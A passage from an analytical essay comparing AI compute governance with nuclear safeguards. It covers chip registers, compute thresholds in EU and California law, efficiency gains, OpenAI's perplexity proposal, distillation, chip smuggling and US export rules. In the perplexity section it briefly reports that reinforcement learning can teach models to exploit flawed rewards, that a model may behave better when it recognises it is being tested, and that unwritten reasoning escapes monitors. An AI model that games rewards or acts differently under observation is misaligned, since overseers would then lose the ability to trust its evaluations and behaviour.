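The result depends heavily on the size of the run. A run a tenth the size uses a tenth of the chips, so inspectors would need about ten times as many samples and the staff would grow to over 2,000. The calculation also covers only runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, since a snapshot from the first half of such a run shows nothing illegal. And by the time inspectors catch a finished run, someone may have copied its weights. Inspectors could catch it sooner by looking for smaller, unfinished runs, but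 this would require more samples.

The hardest part of the scheme, detecting a forged transcript, is still unsolved. A developer who broke the rules would try to invent an innocent transcript that ends in the same weights. Computer scientists had already studied the similar problem of how a developer can prove ownership of a model, and other researchers had found ways to fool the early solutions. Shavit's version is harder because a government might willingly spend more on the forgery than on the training. The inspectors have one advantage because the developer must hand over the transcript without knowing which tests they will run, much as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret.

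The scheme also has practical gaps. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs. Scientists also use these chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from AI training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the scheme, and inspectors could verify only the rest.

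### Chips as centrifuges

Much of the nuclear method carries over to chips, including declarations, serial numbers, random samples and checks on the layout of buildings. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because inspectors can count them individually and the accounts would have no measurement error like the one at Rokkasho.

Chips may be better compared to centrifuges than to uranium. A chip keeps working after it has done a job, and the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work, just as a centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how the operator runs it. Inspectors could not restore the IAEA's record of Iran's centrifuges once monitoring had stopped, and a chip register would have the same weakness. The register would also start out incomplete, because nobody kept such a record for the chips already sold.

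The closest thing to material unaccounted for would be computing time. Take an invented data centre with 50,000 H100s, whose operator says that they stood idle 30 per cent of the time last month:

50,000 × 30 days × 30% = 450,000 chip-days

By Shavit's figures, a run of about 10²⁵ operations takes 115,000 H100-days at full speed. Almost four such runs could be hidden in the idle time, and inspectors would still find every chip in its declared place.

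At a centrifuge plant, environmental sampling can reveal this kind of misuse afterwards, but a finished computation leaves no particles to sample. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, notes that even an inspector in the same room as a running computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its work without special tools. Electricity meters could show that supposedly idle chips were busy, but only if someone had installed the meters beforehand. AI inspectors therefore need monitoring that is already running when the misuse happens, and they have little to fall back on if it fails.

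Chips also become obsolete, unlike plutonium, so a missing chip matters less each year. Baker suggests that inspectors could have old chips stored until they are obsolete instead of watching operators destroy them. But a fixed limit on the number of chips also corresponds to a different amount of computing power each year.

### What exists in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by researchers from both sides (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They start from the need to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

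*Oversight* relies mainly on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could work on site, question employees and examine the hardware, as they do at banks and nuclear plants. These methods exist, but no international body has the right to use them on AI developers. Governments mostly rely on self-reporting. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, says that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

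*Proof* means that the developer shows mathematically or by repetition that a claim is true. A *zero-knowledge proof* does this without revealing the underlying data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights. This is true of fairly small computations, but earlier analyses found such proofs impractical for the largest training runs. Peigné and colleagues dispute that finding, though the method is still only a design at that scale. Recomputation is closer to use. A checker reruns a sample of the declared work on separate machines and compares the answers. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system.

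*Infrastructure* covers checks in the chips or the data centre. Nvidia already sells chips with *confidential computing*, which protects data while the chip is using it and can confirm what software is running, though the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it suitable only for less sensitive work and at a limited scale. Power monitoring is at the prototype stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its owner declared. The method compares new readings with reference recordings, so the experiments include cases where the reference is incomplete or corrupt. A complete system that engineers could fit to existing data centres exists only as a design, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes.

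Shavit's snapshots and transcripts and Baker's register are also still designs. Some researchers would therefore start with an easier task, confirming that chips are only running approved models and not training new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that checking training is probably harder, but warns against putting most of the effort into the easier task, because an agreement could allow some training only if training can be checked.

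Estimates of the remaining work are fairly optimistic. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* found that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. More than a year later, the tools are still not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a survey by a blogger who disclaims expertise. A pause in training agreed today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. If that is right, states could still make an agreement without better tools, but they would lose the use of those data centres until the tools were ready.

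Governments are at a much earlier stage. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI safety and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would not require either country to count chips.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

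In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published the most complete draft treaty built on controlling chips. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and supervise medium-sized ones. The coalition would also find the world's existing AI chips and move them into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

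Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Counting in "H100-equivalents" lets the rule apply to faster chips without an amendment. But such a low limit is hard to check by sampling. If someone took 17 chips from a site that declares 100,000, inspectors would have to ask to see about 12,700 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that any were missing. The draft therefore also relies on intelligence agencies, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

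The draft agreement covers old chips as well as new ones because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, however small their share of the total. Registering only new chips would be easier, and new chips soon outnumber old ones, but the old ones would remain unmonitored. Voluntary registration would not help, since each side would assume the other was hiding some chips.

The draft lets monitored chips keep running existing models, which preserves most of AI's present uses. But the institute admits that a government that left the agreement could seize the chips on its territory and start training quickly. If the coalition had instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. A comparable nuclear case would be a country that keeps a large stock of highly enriched uranium under IAEA seal.

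The institute thinks controlling chips isn't enough. Its draft agreement also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let developers get the same abilities from fewer chips, until dangerous AI could be developed on ordinary consumer computers. The institute estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also review the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, because an unapproved method in one of them would be a sign of forbidden research.

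This second set of controls resembles the Biological Weapons Convention much more than the IAEA's nuclear material accounting. A new training method can fit in a notebook, and the interviewer has to judge whether a researcher is telling the truth about it.

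## The falling amount of computing power needed for a given AI capability

Better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would restrict those methods. The IAEA, by contrast, still plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity". Several AI laws already contain a somewhat similar number, the amount of training compute above which a model gets special treatment.

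### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold by designating it as a systemic risk.

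California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with a threshold ten times as high. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If its annual revenue is also above $500 million, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

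Crossing one of these thresholds gives a developer more duties, whereas the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium is a reason for alarm. The harm from an outdated AI threshold is therefore hard to notice, because developers of dangerous models that fall below it don't have to report anything. No one derived the 10²⁶ figure from a study of what a harmful model requires. A US executive order had used it in 2023, when no known model had reached that level. The IAEA's values had a similarly weak basis.

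### How many chips a fixed result requires

Take an invented training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 90 days. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and the developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

Chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 40% × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

If better methods then reduce the operations needed for the same result by a constant factor each year, the number of chips falls with them:

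| Efficiency gain per year | Chips now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Threefold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| Sixfold | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |

At the sixfold rate, it would take a little over four years for the run to fit on 16 chips, the most that the institute's draft would let anyone keep in one place without monitoring. The calculation assumes the same gain every year and for every size of run. It also leaves out improvements in chip speed, which would lower the numbers further.

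If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb had also fallen sixfold each year, the 1977 figure of 8 kilograms would have become 1.3 kilograms in 1978 and about 220 grams in 1979. By 2010 it would have been less than one atom, which is impossible and a good reason not to extrapolate the sixfold rate very far.

### Estimates of the efficiency gain

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old and new models directly. Ho and colleagues used statistics to combine many benchmarks into one scale, then estimated how much less compute a newer model needed to reach the same level. Their estimate was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which Ho also co-wrote, put the gain at nearly threefold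 a year.

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He wrote that outside estimates had typically been too high. If the overestimates were larger for recent models than for older ones, researchers have underestimated how fast efficiency is improving.

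*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if nothing slowed its research. It also notes that New York's law uses the same threshold as California's. Some of the most capable models on the market may therefore not count as frontier models under either law.

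The disclosure worried people who want international agreements based on compute. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that one such plan would publish new training methods, assuming that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's drafters thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models might not include the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that this year's new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, matching Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations. These are an outsider's guesses, but they are compatible with Kaplan's wording.

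The rate of decline may also change. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

### Whether the gains reach small developers

The table assumes that a better method helps a small run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that this is often false. Earlier research had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and added others from the literature, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

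Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Developers who kept building at the largest scale gained computing efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands, while algorithms for small models improved at a rate much closer to that of hardware.

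Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with made-up numbers, in which one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the extreme case, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

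C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so that C is 10,000. If researchers raise A to 600, a developer with T at 100 still gets a C of 10,000, because the run is too small to benefit. A developer with T at 600 goes from a C of 60,000 to 360,000. Better algorithms still reduce the compute needed for some existing capabilities. Reaching a C of 60,000 took a T of 600 with the old algorithms and takes a T of about 245 with the new ones, but raising A further would not lower that. If all progress were like this, the compute needed for a given capability would stop falling at some level, and a threshold set there would be as stable as the plutonium value.

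Evidence from the Claude models suggests that real progress isn't that extreme, at least for runs somewhat below 10²⁶ operations. The two-year figure of 900 chips corresponds to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still very large by academic standards, so results from very small models may be a poor guide to runs of that size. But if the newest methods work less well at that size, the 900-chip estimate is too low.

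A legal limit could also change what researchers look for. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially, partly because some of the best methods look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts their finding but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. Developers who complied with a lasting limit might get better at small runs, which would make the limit lose its effect sooner. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that smaller developers will catch up in the long run either way, as long as the field still shares some progress.

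### Capability added after training

Both laws count the operations used to make a model, including later fine-tuning, but not those that customers use to run it. A trained model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer or tries it several times. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20 per cent of attempts, and the user has a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. With ten independent attempts:

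Chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The model and its training compute are unchanged, but the user applies ten times as much inference compute. The gain is smaller when the answer is hard to check or the attempts all fail for the same reason.

Inference compute became much more important in 2024 with *reasoning models*, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and whatever behavior earns a reward is strengthened. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Longer answers and the new training arrived together, so the timing can't be used to separate their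 effects.

An agreement that limits a country's total stock of chips would also restrict inference, because inference needs chips. A threshold for each training run would not restrict inference, because a developer could train a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and then sell it with a setting that makes it use much more computing power per answer.

### Lowering the threshold or watching the largest budgets

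Governments can lower a threshold that has become too high. The European Commission can change the EU's figure without new legislation, and the AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress.

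An international body would probably be slower. Adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took 600 days. In that time, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 19 at a rate of sixfold a year.

Negotiators could instead write automatic reductions into the treaty, but they would have to know in advance how fast the computing power needed would fall. If they assumed a sixfold fall each year and the true rate was threefold, the limit would be eight times too strict after three years. Each reduction would also bring more people under the treaty. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 320 of the chips in the example, and one of 10²³ takes about 32, which many companies and universities could afford.

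Another reply is that a threshold can be useful without matching a fixed capability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argued that better methods let more people reach an existing capability and also let the developers with the most chips go further. Those developers would therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and governments could use the time before others caught up to prepare defences.

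The time they would get depends on the same uncertain rate. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's training compute would reach the leader's present level in about two and a half years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, or in a little over four years if it falls threefold. It would take longer if small training runs benefit less from new methods. Even so, a few years' warning is a much more modest aim than that of nuclear safeguards, which are supposed to keep most states from ever getting the bomb.

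Kaplan's disclosure partly supports this reply. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the disclosure also weakens the reply, because if developers spread their compute over thousands of experiments, the company with the most compute may never do a single run above the threshold.

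Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would regulate each company's whole compute budget. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute between customers, safety work and research on more capable models, and an independent auditor would check the figures. A cap would limit the share for capabilities research, which in their illustration falls from 64 to 19 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't expect that to be enough by itself, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. A percentage cap doesn't go out of date the way a threshold set in operations does, but 15 per cent of a growing budget still allows more capabilities research each year, especially as methods improve.

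### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Regulators could also hold the capability fixed and let the compute vary. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed *perplexity* as a measure that developers could share. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called *pretraining loss*, and a lower loss means better prediction.

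Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

An advantage of limiting loss instead of training compute is that the limit still applies when training becomes more efficient. A developer that finds a method six times as efficient reaches the same limit with a sixth of the chips. Loss also takes longer to hit a ceiling than ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning.

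OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on part of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If better methods caused that change, a compute threshold might have missed much of it.

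Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. One objection is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
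| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive Claude models also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Like compute, loss therefore lacks a fixed relation to harm, though for a different reason.

Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse with little harm to the finished product, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining or adding other training goals. Customers don't pay for low loss, but they do pay for capability, so a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying to the evaluators.

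The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. If a task's reward has a flaw, intense training can teach the model to exploit it. To support this objection, Anthropic compared four recent Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Scores improved steadily with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because models that have it can do more reasoning without writing it down, and monitors can't read that reasoning.

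The first two objections seem strong even to someone who distrusts a company arguing about its own regulation, since the first rests largely on its competitor's data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the numbers but also thinks perplexity misses at least half the picture. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different test data and divide text into pieces differently. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but we can't tell from these figures which model is better. An independent body could test every model on the same secret text, but none routinely has access to unreleased models.

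The relation between loss and capability varies even within one company. The improvement in OpenAI's loss has sped up much more than the improvement in its capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis from researchers at METR that models differ in how well they use longer answers. If the hypothesis is right, inference compute complicates limits on loss as well as limits on training.

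Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test unreleased models. Developers would also wait some days before using a new model for AI research, to allow time for testing.

A capability index also needs maintenance. Someone has to add harder benchmarks as models approach top scores on the old ones, and decide how scores on the two sets compare. A company close to the limit would have a strong incentive to dispute those decisions.

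## Copied models, dispersed chips and general use

A limit on training compute applies while a developer is building a model. Once the model exists, anyone who has its weights can copy them, so weights are not conserved the way plutonium is.

### Open-weight models

*Open-weight* models are those whose developers publish the weights. The strongest come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and are some months behind the best closed models. If a developer discovers after release that its model can help with something dangerous, it can't recall the copies. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, using far less compute than the original training took.

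In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It left out open-weight models, since an export licence does little to control a file that is already on the public internet. The government never enforced the rule. A new rule formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

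The best reply to the copying problem is that a file does nothing without chips to run it. How many chips depends on the model's size. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in 2025 with about a trillion *parameters*, the individual numbers in the weights. If each takes one byte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

Memory = 10¹² × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

Chips = 1,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 13

That is fewer than the 16 H100s that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored in one place. Controls on chips could still help against large-scale use. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 chips can run 100 copies of an AI agent at once. Running a million agents, for mass fraud or to speed up weapons research, would then take 160,000 chips, which inspectors could look for, but 16 would be enough for someone who wanted a single set of instructions.

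### Distillation into small models

Developers can also transfer part of a large model's ability to a small one by *distillation*, training the small model on the large one's outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its large model R1. One with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, while R1, which was almost a hundred times larger, solved 79.8 per cent. A compressed version of this small model fits on an ordinary laptop.

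Distillation takes little computing power if the small model already has its basic training. A standard approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For an invented set of examples with 10 billion tokens:

Operations = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 4.2 × 10²⁰

At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, one H100 would finish the training in about 12 days, and 16 would take less than a day. The large model would first have to write the examples, which would take about 23 days at 5,000 tokens a second. The whole project could therefore stay within the draft treaty's unmonitored limit, and its training run would use less than 1/20,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

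So the reply about chips mostly fails for small models. But the small model may have lost some of R1's abilities despite its good score in mathematics, and small models generally remember fewer facts. Chip controls still restrict abilities that only large models have, though fewer abilities require a large model as training methods improve.

Distillation also weakens the protection that closed models get from secret weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer can close such accounts and limit what its model reveals, but the answers it sells can still be used to train another model.

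Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated because of smaller models and more efficient methods. It proposes keeping export controls and adding compute thresholds, limits on how people can query models, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. These additions would make evasion harder for someone who depends on a company's servers, but they would not affect someone who runs a distilled model on a laptop.

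### Whether suppliers can withhold chips

Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, so controlling chips would still be useful if suppliers could keep them from particular buyers. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Lauren Kahn doubt that suppliers can do this for long. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and AI has no such input.

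Horowitz and Kahn accept that compute comes closest to a stable physical target, because TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate their parts of the industry. But smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies could learn to make their own. Export controls also give buyers a reason to look for substitutes. If open-weight models are good enough for most business, criminal and military uses, states will have less need for large stocks of the best chips. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay the spread of a general-purpose technology but can't prevent it.

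The contrast with nuclear material is a little too sharp. Uranium ore is fairly common, and Pakistan and North Korea made their own fissile material despite the suppliers' controls. Suppliers can still make a bomb slower and more expensive to build by withholding help with enrichment and reprocessing. Chip controls might slow AI development and raise its cost in the same way, depending on how many chips get through and how quickly China can replace the ones that don't.

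#### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and journalists alleged had been diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the amount each seemed to sell. The two medians were fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000, but both methods rely on guesses about unseen trade. For the first, Epoch assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate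 fraud.

Customs records offer another check, similar to a material balance. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the $3.2 billion gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records as well as trade data and identified further routes, including purchases by universities.

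The nearest thing so far to a chip inventory had a confusing result. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited it at the US government's request and found about 86,000, as Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

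Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data-centre operators it said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia, which had sold the chips, did the checking itself, whereas an IAEA inspector would have sealed or measured the stock independently.

Nvidia's public position has changed too. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said there was no evidence of any diversion. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was happening.

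Losing the same share of nuclear material would be catastrophic, because three per cent of the material under IAEA safeguards in 2022 was about 6,900 significant quantities. Losing three per cent of the world's chips is serious but less decisive, because 660,000 H100s leave their owners far behind the largest American companies. Chip controls meant to preserve a lead can therefore tolerate leaks that nuclear safeguards can't. But 660,000 untracked chips are far too many if the purpose is to stop anyone at all from training a dangerous model, since the 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example needed only 32,000.

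#### China's own chips

China's incentive to replace imported chips predates American export controls. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* points out that China announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014 and in 2015 set a goal of replacing imports, years before the controls of October 2022. It also says progress is hard because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands accounted for nearly 90 per cent of sales of advanced chip-making equipment, and China would have to reproduce almost a dozen types of extremely complicated machine.

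Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and slower chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two gaps and estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because export controls restrict the equipment and parts it needs.

Analysts nevertheless expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Both forecasts can be right, since a country can stop buying foreign chips and still have much less computing power. On this evidence, the suppliers' advantage will probably last several more years. That helps an agreement made soon, but a treaty meant to last as long as the NPT would need China to join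 as a supplier.

### The American chip rules of late 2026

A company can use chips over the internet without possessing them, which it can't do with uranium. Chinese companies have legally rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap by aligning the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a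 higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit still allows fairly large training runs, because 760 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

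The same government has been loosening other controls, which shows that a supplier able to withhold chips may still decide to sell them. In January 2026 BIS moved exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy.

The Chip Security Act would help officials locate exported chips. It had not become law by early December 2026, though it was close. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

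Within a year of becoming law, the act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The options include audits, statements by the owner, and location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A location check can show that a chip isn't in Beijing, but not what it is computing or for whom.

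The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A more practical weakness is that the March 2026 text calls for "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a visit they expect. The IAEA makes unannounced visits to centrifuge halls to guard against the same problem.

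### Training across many sites

BIS's rule counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. This works for sites with fast connections and shared workloads, but researchers are learning to train models over much weaker links.

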